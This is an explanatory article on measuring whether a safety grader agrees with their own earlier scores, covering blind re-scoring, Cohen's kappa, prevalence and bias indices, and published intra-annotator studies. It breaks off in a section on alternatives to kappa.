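# Measuring whether a safety grader agrees with their own earlier scores: blind re-scoring, Cohen's kappa and drift toward leniency

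## What is intra-annotator consistency, and why does it matter in safety grading?

Intra-annotator consistency is the extent to which one person gives the same item the same score on two separate occasions. Annotation means labeling texts, images or recordings; medical researchers use the term intra-rater reliability. Consistency matters for AI safety because many safety evaluations depend on one person to decide which chatbot responses are unacceptable. If that person's idea of "unacceptable" changes from one month to the next, the results change too, even if the chatbot stays the same.

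### What a safety grader does

A safety grader scores each response using a rubric, a written list of questions called criteria. The rubric in *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, covers five areas: whether the chatbot notices statements that suggest suicide risk, whether it asks clarifying questions about them, whether it guides the user to human support, whether its style is supportive, and whether it reminds the user of AI's limits and avoids fuelling harmful behaviour. Other rubrics are longer. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers using 22 criteria, which range from recognising self-harm to taking a minor's emotional dependence into account when refusing romantic role-play.

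In the simplest scheme, the grader marks each response pass or fail on every criterion, where fail means the grader judges that the response violates the criterion. (Mock and colleagues also allow "partial".) Grading a hundred responses on five criteria produces five hundred verdicts, which people often summarize as a fail rate. Mock and colleagues, for example, report that chatbots failed 43.3% of the time across their criteria by default, and 24.9% of the time with a system prompt that identified the user as a teenager.

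Most of these verdicts require judgment. If a chatbot tells a frightened sixteen-year-old that "it might help to talk to someone", the grader has to decide whether that counts as guiding the user to human support. A rubric can narrow the question but can't cover every phrasing, so the grader also needs a threshold for how bad a response must seem before it fails. That threshold is mostly in the grader's head. It can shift between April and June, and the grader may not notice.

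The grader can also be a language model, usually called an LLM judge. In both of these evaluations, an LLM judge applied the rubric that clinicians had helped develop. People then tend to check the judge's grading.

### Why there is often only one

Clinical experts are hard to recruit. Mock and colleagues advertised for clinicians, received more than 100 applications, interviewed 19 people and hired seven after a paid trial. Another five joined through earlier collaborations. The twelve clinicians wrote scenarios and worked on the criteria through 11 rounds of review, but with 32,555 conversations to score, the team had a language model do it. A smaller project may have only one clinician for a few afternoons.

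The material is also unpleasant and sometimes distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares content moderators with red-teamers, who provoke a model into producing harmful output and document the results. Repeated exposure to distressing content is well known to affect moderators' mental health, and red-teamers run similar risks. Adding another grader means another person has to read all of the material, which is a decent reason to keep the number of graders small.

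*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot. Having one expert eliminates conflicts between annotators and keeps a team from stalling, which seems sensible for a product team that has to ship something. But the same grader may still fail a response today and pass it in a fortnight, and nobody will find out as long as each response has only one score.

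The labels in a dataset can depend heavily on one expert. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, to test how well moderation tools and language models measure the severity of suicide risk. The grading problem is the same as for chatbot responses, although the items are posts by people and the labels have four levels (Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt) instead of two. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist with more than ten years of experience after residency, defined the levels and labelled all 516 posts. Two psychiatrists from his department, who did not help write the definitions, labelled a random 20. Each pair of raters disagreed on two or three of those 20 posts, and never by more than one level.

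That leaves 496 labels that rest on Kim alone. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a higher score on their benchmark means a system agrees more closely with this one clinician, not that it is more correct. They also conclude little from a check of 20 posts, except that clinicians other than the author can follow the rubric.

All three psychiatrists, apparently including Kim, labelled the 20 posts without seeing his original labels. If so, Kim labelled each of those posts twice, and comparing his two sets of labels would have measured his consistency with himself. The agreement figures in the paper's reliability section compare different raters.

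Some studies also use a single human grader to check automated ones. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), an AI system judged 5,000 responses safe or unsafe, and one human rater reviewed 226 of them without seeing its labels. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) relies on one psychiatrist for its expert scores of whole conversations, though 27 clinicians also rated individual exchanges. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the author designed the rubric and was also the only person to check the automated scoring, on 50 cases. The author's scores matched the automated ones in 90% of those cases, and the paper lists its reliance on a single evaluator as a limitation.

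A figure like that 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how consistently the human scores. Some of the mismatches may be the automated grader's errors. Others may be cases that the same person would have scored differently a week later, so the human's inconsistency counts against the automated grader.

### Agreeing with oneself, agreeing with others, being right

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff separates three properties that people tend to lump together as "reliability". Stability is whether one coder can repeat their own coding of the same documents. Replicability is whether different coders, working independently from the same instructions, produce the same data. Accuracy is whether the coding matches a trusted standard. In safety grading, stability is called intra-annotator consistency, replicability is called inter-annotator agreement,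 and accuracy means that the scores are right.

A grader can be consistent without being right. For the criterion about guiding a suicidal user to human support, a grader might believe that any response with a hotline number passes. Suppose ten responses give the number in their last line, after three paragraphs that encourage the user to tell nobody. The grader passes all ten in March and again in April. The scores are perfectly consistent, but on any sensible reading of the criterion all ten are wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the similar example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

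A second grader might have caught the mistake if they didn't share the belief about hotline numbers. But Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that two observers of one event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. So agreement between graders doesn't guarantee accuracy either, though it is harder to achieve than agreement with oneself and is stronger evidence. Krippendorff accordingly ranks replicability (agreement between coders) above stability (agreement with oneself), and accuracy above both. Replicability is the stronger test because two graders' scores will diverge if they read the rubric differently or if either of them is erratic.

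Accuracy would be better still, but a trusted standard is seldom available, and where one exists for every item there is little point in grading. This is why Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard reproducibility, their word for agreement between independent observers, as arguably the strongest and most feasible kind of reliability to test. Testing it requires a second observer, however. An evaluation with one grader and no answer key can only compare the grader's scores with the same grader's earlier ones. Krippendorff ranks this as the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, but it is the only one such an evaluation can produce by itself.

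If a grader passes a response in March and fails the same response in April under the same rubric, either at least one score is wrong or the rubric doesn't settle the case. An evaluator would want to know about either problem. Artstein and Poesio make the general point that labels must be shown to be reliable before they can be shown to be valid, meaning that they capture what they are supposed to capture.

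Graders' consistency with their own earlier scores might also help explain why they disagree with each other. When two graders disagree but each repeats their own scores faithfully, they probably hold different standards. When neither can repeat their own scores, the item or the rubric may be unclear. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) propose sorting items by both agreement between annotators and agreement within annotators, but their own experiment did not support the idea. Two researchers marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these categories did not explain how often annotators agreed with each other or with themselves. The researchers also had great trouble agreeing on the categories. The two measures are still distinct, but it is less certain that comparing them can show why graders disagree.

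Few researchers in the field measure intra-annotator agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics research, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 relevant publications that reported it. Many of the other papers had no need for it, but researchers in the field have long reported agreement between annotators as standard. Leaving out each annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels amounts to assuming that people repeat themselves perfectly.

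### Blind re-scoring and its four outcomes

Blind re-scoring tests that assumption. The evaluator takes a sample of responses that the grader has already scored, removes the scores so that the grader can't copy them, and waits until the grader is unlikely to remember them. The grader then scores the responses again with the same rubric. Ideally the evaluator mixes the repeats with new responses, so that the grader doesn't know which are repeats and can't take special care over them. Abercrombie and colleagues left two weeks between the sessions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. The repeats came after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and no second rating was more than one point away from the first.

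When the only scores are pass and fail, a response's first and second scores on a given criterion can combine in four ways, and a two-by-two table shows how often each combination occurs.

| | Second session: fail | Second session: pass |
|---|---|---|
| **First session: fail** | a | b |
| **First session: pass** | c | d |

Cell a is the number of responses the grader failed both times, and d is the number the grader passed both times. Cell b is the number that went from fail to pass, and c is the number that went from pass to fail. The responses in b and c are the discordant items.

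Raw agreement is the share of responses that got the same score twice, or (a + d) divided by the total. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders sort 100 utterances and agree on 20 of one type and 50 of the other, so raw agreement is 70%. Here, one grader's two sessions take the place of the two coders. The table also gives the fail rate in each session, which is (a + b) for the first and (a + c) for the second, both divided by the total.

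Now take three invented re-scorings of 100 responses each.

| | a | b | c | d | Raw agreement | Fail rate, first session | Fail rate, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 47 | 3 | 3 | 47 | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| **Table B** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 92 | 94% | 5% | 5% |
| **Table C** | 2 | 6 | 0 | 92 | 94% | 8% | 2% |

Table A could come from a criterion that chatbots often fail. Half of the responses fail, which is not far from the overall rate Mock and colleagues found without the teen-aware prompt. Table B comes from a near-saturated criterion, on which almost every response gets the same score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes such lopsided labels as common in safety evaluation, with some settings in which nearly every judgement about refusal is "no".

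The grader changed six scores in each table. In Tables A and B, three changed in each direction, so the fail rate stayed the same. Changes with no consistent direction are noise. In Table C, all six changed from fail to pass. The grader failed eight responses in the first session and two in the second, so the chatbot's measured fail rate fell from 8% to 2% even though its responses were the same. We would expect this if the grader's threshold had shifted toward leniency, which is a kind of drift, but with only six changes, luck is still possible.

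A reader who sees only that the grader "agreed with their earlier scores 94% of the time" can't tell which of these tables the figure came from. Other statistics include Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, and tests for drift. Which of them can distinguish Table A from Table B, and which can detect the change in the grader's scoring in Table C?

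## How often do people change their own labels when they grade the same item again?

The grader in Tables A, B and C changed six verdicts out of 100. In published studies, people have changed from about 2% to more than 25% of their labels, mostly on tasks other than safety grading. Much of that spread comes from differences in which items people saw again, how long they waited, how many labels they could choose from, and whether they labeled from scratch.

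### One label in four

Abercrombie and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave crowdworkers in the United States 50 items in each of four tasks, then the same items again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed both rounds of every task, producing 3,200 pairs of labels.

Two of the tasks were about social judgment. In one, people decide whether a text is offensive, and in the other, whether its sentiment is positive, negative or neither. The other two tasks were about language. In textual entailment, people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In this experiment's version of anaphora resolution, they decide whether an expression such as "it" refers to anything.

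| Task | Labels to choose from | Agreement with own earlier labels | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Textual entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People agreed with themselves more than with each other on every task, but they still changed about one label in four. Self-agreement on offensive language, the task nearest to safety grading, was in the middle of the range. An earlier study of hate-speech labelling by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), which used the same recruitment platform and a similar interval between labelling rounds, found almost the same self-agreement, at 74.5%.

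The least consistent of the 16 workers repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't account for the changes. Inattention may still have played some part, as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge, since crowdworkers have little reason to think hard about each item. But the 14 people who dropped out may have been less conscientious than those who stayed, in which case the result overstates how consistent people are.

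Agreement of 74.4% on offensive language is also less impressive than it sounds, because some labels match by chance. With two labels, a person who tossed a coin for every item in both sessions would match their earlier labels about half the time. If people had a firm view of some texts and tossed a coin for the rest, 74.4% agreement would mean that they had a firm view of only about 49% of the texts and matched by luck on half of the others. Real judgments don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows how much luck a raw percentage can include. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged only 0.23 across the items for people's agreement with themselves.

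### Which items people see again

Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which each dataset's original annotators had disagreed strongly, rather than a random sample. This almost certainly lowered the figure, because a text that divides a group is often one that a single person could label either way.

A random sample of chatbot responses would contain many easy cases. If 20 of every 100 responses were contested, and a grader repeated 74% of their verdicts on those and 99% on the other 80, the overall figure would be 94%, as in Tables A, B and C. So a grader who agrees with themselves 94% of the time may be no steadier on hard cases than the crowdworkers were. Hard cases matter most in a safety evaluation, because most people can recognise a response that openly encourages self-harm without an expert's help.

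A study that re-scored Estonian texts had similar results. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). The researchers then picked 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, plus 30 on which the scores were closer. Two of the three annotators scored these 250 texts again after four months.

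The correlation between old and new scores was 0.579 for one annotator and 0.419 for the other, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The more the annotators had initially disagreed about a text, the more each changed their own score. On texts with little initial disagreement, most changes were 25 points or less.

Oddly, each of the two annotators in this study agreed more with the other's second-session scores, at a correlation of 0.678, than with their own earlier scores. The selection of texts probably explains much of this. Gailit and colleagues chose most of the texts because the first scores clashed, and clashing scores include more than the usual share of slips and eccentric readings. The second scores weren't selected this way, so they were more ordinary. This effect doesn't apply to the crowdworkers' figure, because Abercrombie and colleagues selected items by other people's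 labels. Those items were harder than average, but the crowdworkers' first labels for them were not unusual.

An evaluator could easily repeat the Estonian pattern by accident. If they ask a grader to re-score only the verdicts that seemed surprising, they will find more changes than in a random sample and may conclude that the grader is erratic.

### Does a changed label mean that the item is unclear?

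Abercrombie and colleagues propose a matrix that sorts items by both kinds of agreement. The percentages below are the shares of their 200 items in each cell.

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement with own earlier labels** | People hold different but settled views (14.5%) | The item is straightforward (40%) |
| **Low agreement with own earlier labels** | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or values that changed between sessions (9%) |

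Abercrombie and colleagues expected few items in the bottom right cell, since people who keep changing their own labels should seldom agree with each other. An exception could arise if a public event such as #MeToo moved everyone's views in the same direction.

About three quarters of the items fell in the two cells where both kinds of agreement were high or both were low. This fits the idea that people tend to change their own labels on the same items that a group disagrees about, but it doesn't show that the names in the cells are right. The categories that two researchers assigned by reading the items had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement (p = 0.26).

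The matrix may be wrong, or the test may have been too weak to support it. Kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.47 on entailment to 0.02 on anaphora, which is practically chance. They settled their differences by discussion with a third researcher, but categories that trained readers can't apply in the same way are a poor basis for measuring anything else.

The results also failed to support Abercrombie and colleagues' second prediction, that people would be more stable on the social tasks, where they could draw on settled opinions, than on the linguistic ones. Self-agreement was highest on anaphora and lowest on sentiment, and only the difference between those two tasks was statistically significant. Even if the matrix worked, it would be of limited use for a safety evaluation with one grader, because its columns require a second grader. A changed verdict alone doesn't show whether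 the rubric, the response or the grader is the source of the inconsistency.

### More labels and thinner definitions

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports the lowest figures, which come from a single expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption", "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart.

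The expert was fairly consistent about where segments begin, with kappa ranging from 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth. Kappa for the functions ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. The expert made both kinds of decision in the same sessions and had devised the scheme, so neither the passage of time nor unfamiliarity with the scheme can explain the gap.

However, a cut is a yes-or-no decision, whereas a function is a choice among seven labels, which the scheme named but didn't define. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so having more labels doesn't automatically lower it, but a longer list has more neighbouring labels that a reader can confuse. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same sequence of functions in each reading but started a function one step earlier or later. The same passage could be the end of an "exchange" in one reading and the start of a "disruption" in the next.

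Shvets values this variation as a record of how a person interprets a text that has no correct reading, which seems fair for a myth. But it also shows that people evidently don't always apply their own criteria the same way twice. That is less welcome to a safety evaluator who wants the same response to get the same verdict in April and June, particularly if the rubric consists of short criteria that the grader wrote and never spelled out.

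Pass/fail scoring hides some of this movement. If a grader would rate a response's harm at 85 out of 100 in one session and 65 in the next, the verdict changes only if the threshold lies between the two. On a scale from 0 to 100, almost everybody will change almost every score a little. This is one reason the Estonian correlations and the crowdworkers' percentages can't be compared directly.

### Time and memory

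Consistency appears to fall as the gap between sessions grows. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) measured this in a pilot project where annotators linked the words of Chinese sentences to the matching words of their English translations. They compared repeat annotations with the originals using an F-score, which is 100% when the two sets of links are identical and falls when either set has links the other lacks.

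| Interval | F-score |
|---|---|
| One week | 98.15% |
| Two weeks | 97.07% |
| One month | 94.51% |

Agreement was high, presumably because many words have one obvious counterpart and detailed rules covered the difficult ones. But the shortfall from perfect agreement roughly tripled, from 1.85 percentage points after one week to 5.49 after one month. Abercrombie and colleagues report that Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) also found a decline over much shorter intervals, with people who rated the sentiment of words and phrases on a scale becoming less consistent as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days.

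Both results fit the idea that graders partly remember their earlier verdicts and, after a short gap, may repeat them without judging the response afresh. The decline could also mean that the grader's standards changed between gradings, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. After four months, the two Estonian annotators recognised some of the texts, including a news story about a house fire, but both said they didn't remember the scores they had given.

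Some of the self-agreement reported in published studies may come from people remembering their earlier labels. Of the 56 papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review, 15 don't make clear how much time passed before relabelling, and in most of the others people relabelled the items in the same session.

The same caution applies to a study of people grading an AI system's answers. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, asked five experts to grade answers from ChatInvent, a chemistry assistant that the drug company AstraZeneca uses. The experts chose one of three labels for each of four qualities, such as completeness and relevance. Five of the 35 questions were repeats.

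On those repeats, the experts gave the same label 82% of the time on average. Weighted kappa, which counts a small change in label as less disagreement than a complete reversal, was 0.69. The task resembles safety grading, since an expert uses a written rubric to grade a machine's answer. The conditions favoured consistency, because the repeats were in the same set as the originals and the experts could see notes on what a good answer should contain.

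That estimate is rough because there were so few repeats. Each expert judged five questions twice on four qualities, which gives 20 pairs of labels per expert. Each quality has only five of those pairs, so one changed label moves an expert's self-agreement on that quality by 20 percentage points.

### Starting from somebody else's answers

A grader who corrects existing labels will usually look more consistent than one who labels from scratch. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes a project that labeled inventories of household goods from medieval Marseille by correction. A parser, a program that labels the grammar of each word, processed each batch of sentences first. An expert then corrected its output, and the corrected sentences were used to train the next version of the parser. The expert corrected 54% of the words and punctuation marks at first, but only 14% to 18% once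 the parser had improved.

If the expert corrected the same output twice at that later stage, most of the labels would match because the parser had supplied them both times. A person who accepted every suggestion in both sessions would reach 100% agreement without reading the text. Agreement would also be higher because the inventories are repetitive lists, whose most common kind of sentence is a marker word, a number and a noun. Ten grammatical patterns cover 44% of all the sentences, so someone who has decided how to label one pattern can label hundreds of sentences the same way.

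The equivalent in a safety evaluation is a person who reviews an LLM judge's verdicts and overrules the ones that look wrong. If the reviewer sees the same verdicts in both sessions, their self-agreement will be high partly for that reason, so it doesn't measure how consistently they would grade alone.

### People who rated AI responses twice

The closest evidence on safety judgments comes from datasets that weren't designed to test consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two collections of human ratings for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses to their own prompts, on both ordinary and sensitive subjects. In PluriHarms, participants rated how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100.

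PRISM yielded 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges where the same person rated both exchanges in each pair. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

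Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a minority of very consistent people supplied most of the pairs, or the median excludes people with no inconsistencies. The pooled 20% is safer to quote, though it is a poor guide to how consistent a typical annotator is.

PluriHarms covers a subject closer to safety, but its annotators never rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts by similarity and judged three pairs equivalent in meaning. Across 281 comparisons on those pairs, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan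 to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

The second wording sounds more like engineering and less like sabotage, so the annotator may have been responding to a difference that the researchers thought irrelevant. Wording can't explain why a grader fails a response in one session and passes the identical response in another. The reactor case is therefore better evidence that wording affects people's labels than that people label the same item inconsistently.

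Neither dataset is a blind re-scoring of chatbot responses against a safety rubric. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used collections of human feedback, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so self-agreement usually can't be checked. Of the 56 papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review, which is based on searches from September 2022, only one concerned abusive language. Self-agreement in safety grading has rarely been measured, so an evaluator who finds that a grader changed six of 100 verdicts has very little to compare that with.

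## Why can two sessions agree on 94% of items and still have a low kappa?

Cohen's kappa compares the number of verdicts a grader changed with the number expected if the two sessions were unrelated. In Table A, where half of the responses failed, unrelated sessions would differ on about 50 of the 100 responses, so six changes are very few. In Table B, where only five responses failed in each session, unrelated sessions would differ on nine or ten, so six changes are only about a third fewer than expected. Kappa is therefore 0.88 for Table A and 0.37 for Table B, although raw agreement is 94% in both.

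### From raw agreement to kappa

The calculation starts with chance agreement, which is the raw agreement expected if each session kept its fail rate but the two sessions' verdicts were independent. In Table B the grader failed 5% of the responses each time, so a response would fail twice by chance with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and pass twice with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905, which means that a grader who failed five responses at random in each session would agree with themselves about 90% of the time, on average.

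Kappa divides the improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In Table B, raw agreement exceeds chance agreement by 0.94 − 0.905 = 0.035. Perfect agreement would exceed it by 0.095, so kappa is 0.035 ÷ 0.095 = 0.37. The same steps apply to the other tables. In Table C, the fail rate differs between the two sessions, so each product in the chance calculation uses one rate from each session.

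| | Fail rates | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 50%, 50% | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88 |
| **Table B** | 5%, 5% | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 | 0.035 ÷ 0.095 = 0.37 |
| **Table C** | 8%, 2% | 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.92 × 0.98 = 0.903 | 0.037 ÷ 0.097 = 0.38 |

Rearranging the formula gives the exact size of the gap between the two figures:

raw agreement − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − kappa)

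The gap between raw agreement and kappa is 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.06 for Table A and 0.905 × 0.63 = 0.57 for Table B. If the grader repeats every verdict, kappa is 1 and there is no gap. If the grader changes some verdicts, the gap at a given level of raw agreement grows as chance agreement rises.

High raw agreement is also hard to avoid when nearly everything passes. With five fails in each session, the two sessions can differ on at most ten of the 100 responses, so raw agreement can't fall below 90%. *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the example of two raters who each label 90% of items positive, and who must therefore agree on at least 80% of items.

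### When a session contains no fails

Suppose the grader fails three of 100 responses in the first session and none in the second. Raw agreement is 97%. Because everything passes the second time, the agreement expected by chance equals the share that passed the first time. That is also 97%, so kappa is 0.

If the grader passes every response in the second session, kappa is 0 whether they failed one response or forty in the first. This makes some sense, because a session in which everything passes doesn't show which responses the grader thinks are worse. But changing forty fails to passes is a much larger shift toward leniency than changing one, and kappa doesn't reflect the difference.

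High agreement with a low kappa occurs in real studies with few items. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) reports on pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, who assessed patients for personality disorders in interviews held four to six weeks apart. One pair saw ten patients. One rater diagnosed dependent personality disorder in a single patient and the other in none, so they agreed on 90% of the patients but had a kappa of 0.

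If both sessions pass every item, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Another pair of raters in the same study found narcissistic personality disorder in none of 16 patients. The paper reports their kappa as 1.000, which is a reasonable way to describe unanimous raters but doesn't follow from the formula.

If kappa is undefined for one criterion in a rubric, the average kappa across criteria is undefined too. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes a way to avoid this by averaging raw agreement and chance agreement across the criteria first, then applying the kappa formula once. Suppose a rubric has three criteria, where the first has the results in Table A, the second has those in Table B, and no item fails the third in either session. Average raw agreement is 0.96, average chance agreement is 0.80,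 and the pooled kappa is about 0.80.

Leaving out the third criterion gives the same pooled kappa, so perfect agreement on it has no effect. The pooled kappa is also much closer to Table A's 0.88 than to Table B's 0.37, because a criterion with low chance agreement influences it more. A safety evaluator who reports only the pooled kappa could hide poor consistency on a criterion that rarely fails. Moons and Vandervieren advise checking the separate kappas as well.

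### Two paradoxes and two indices

Raw agreement can be high and kappa low when most items fall into one category. This is one of two paradoxes of kappa that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with invented tables. In two of them, the raters agree on 85 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.70 when they agree on 40 items of one kind and 45 of the other, but 0.32 when they agree on 80 of one kind and five of the other.

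The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters use the categories at different rates. Two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples both have 60% agreement. If each is read as two sessions by one grader, kappa is 0.13 when the fail rate rises from 60% to 70%, and 0.26 when it falls from 60% to 30%, even though the second shift is larger.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) suggested reporting two extra numbers with kappa to show these effects. The prevalence index is (a − d) divided by the number of items. It is 0 when the two sessions agree on as many fails as passes, and close to 1 or −1 when nearly all the agreement is of one kind. The bias index is the difference between b and c, divided by the number of items, which equals the difference between the two sessions' fail rates.

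| | Prevalence index | Bias index |
|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 0 | 0 |
| **Table B** | −0.90 | 0 |
| **Table C** | −0.90 | 0.06 |

Some algebra connects the indices to kappa:

chance agreement = (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²) ÷ 2

A lopsided table has a large prevalence index, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. A difference between the two sessions' fail rates raises kappa, because the sessions would then agree less often by chance.

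This explains why Table C has a slightly higher kappa than Table B, 0.38 against 0.37, even though the grader's threshold appears to have moved in Table C and not in Table B. The squared prevalence index is 0.81 in both tables. Table C's squared bias index is only 0.0036, which lowers chance agreement from 0.905 to 0.903. The difference in kappa is trivial, but anyone who took the lower kappa as the sign of drift would pick the wrong table.

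An older coefficient, Scott's pi, removes this quirk. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' rates (*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*). The average fail rate is 5% in both Table B and Table C, so Scott's pi is 0.37 for both.

### Dogs' eyes and refused requests

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of low kappa despite high agreement. Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the drainage angle in the eyes of 60 dogs and judged from each eye whether the dog was healthy enough to breed from, answering "no" only if the eye was severely abnormal. For the left eyes, both answered "yes" for 52 dogs and "no" for one, and they disagreed on the other seven. Raw agreement was 88%, chance agreement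 was 86%, and kappa was 0.18.

Kowalska and colleagues then changed the table by hand. They kept the seven disagreements but split the 53 agreements almost evenly, into 27 yeses and 26 noes, and kappa rose to 0.77. This isolates the effect of prevalence, though the examiners now agree on 26 severe cases, while in the real data they agree on only one.

The answers for the right eyes were nearly as lopsided, with 51 agreed yeses, six agreed noes and one disagreement, but kappa was 0.91. So kappa can be high even when one category is rare. Both examiners answered "no" for six of the seven right eyes that got at least one "no", but for only one of the eight such left eyes.

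Kowalska and colleagues also report the highest kappa possible given each rater's totals. For the left eyes it was only 0.41, because one examiner said "no" seven times and the other twice, so they had to disagree on some eyes. In Table C, the grader failed eight responses in the first session and two in the second. Both of those two had also failed the first time, so the table's kappa of 0.38 is the highest possible with those totals. With Table B's fail rates, kappa could have reached 1.

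*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports a more extreme case from safety evaluation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six LLM judges score 300 responses to requests for things such as financial advice, each in English and translated into five other languages. One criterion was whether the chatbot had refused to answer. The researchers measured how far each judge agreed with itself across the six languages, which resembles re-scoring except that the wording changes.

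They reported the percentage overlap and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like Scott's pi, alpha estimates the chance level from the pooled labels, but it also works for more than two sets of labels.

| Judge | Overlap on refusal | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 |
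| Gemma-3-27B | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | undefined |

Command-A's verdicts overlapped between languages slightly more than Gemini's did, yet its alpha is 0. Each judge gave 1,800 verdicts on refusal, six for each response, one per language. If a judge answered "no" 1,799 times and "yes" once, the average overlap between languages would be 99.89% and alpha would be exactly 0, as for Command-A and Gemma. If the judge had also called one other response a refusal in all six languages, the overlap would be the same but alpha would be 0.86. That is almost exactly Gemini's result, so the difference between 0 and 0.86 may come down to a single refused request.

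For requests about violence and other overt harms, which the chatbot often refused, Command-A's overlap on refusal fell to 95.97% and its alpha rose to 0.91. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the near-perfect overlap on advice requests reflects how common one label was, not reliable judging. They also warn that alpha and kappa can be misleadingly low in such data. Neither the 99.89% overlap nor an alpha of 0 that depends on one stray verdict is good evidence of how reliably the judge recognises refusals.

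### Other ways to score the same verdicts

Statisticians have proposed several substitutes for kappa, which measure different things. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which Byrt and colleagues introduced with their indices. It sets chance agreement at 0.5 regardless of the fail rates, which reduces the formula to 2 × raw agreement − 1. For Table B, PABAK is 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88, the same as for Table A. This is the kappa that the same raw agreement would have produced if fails and passes had been equally common. Because PABAK depends only on raw agreement, it provides no information beyond it.

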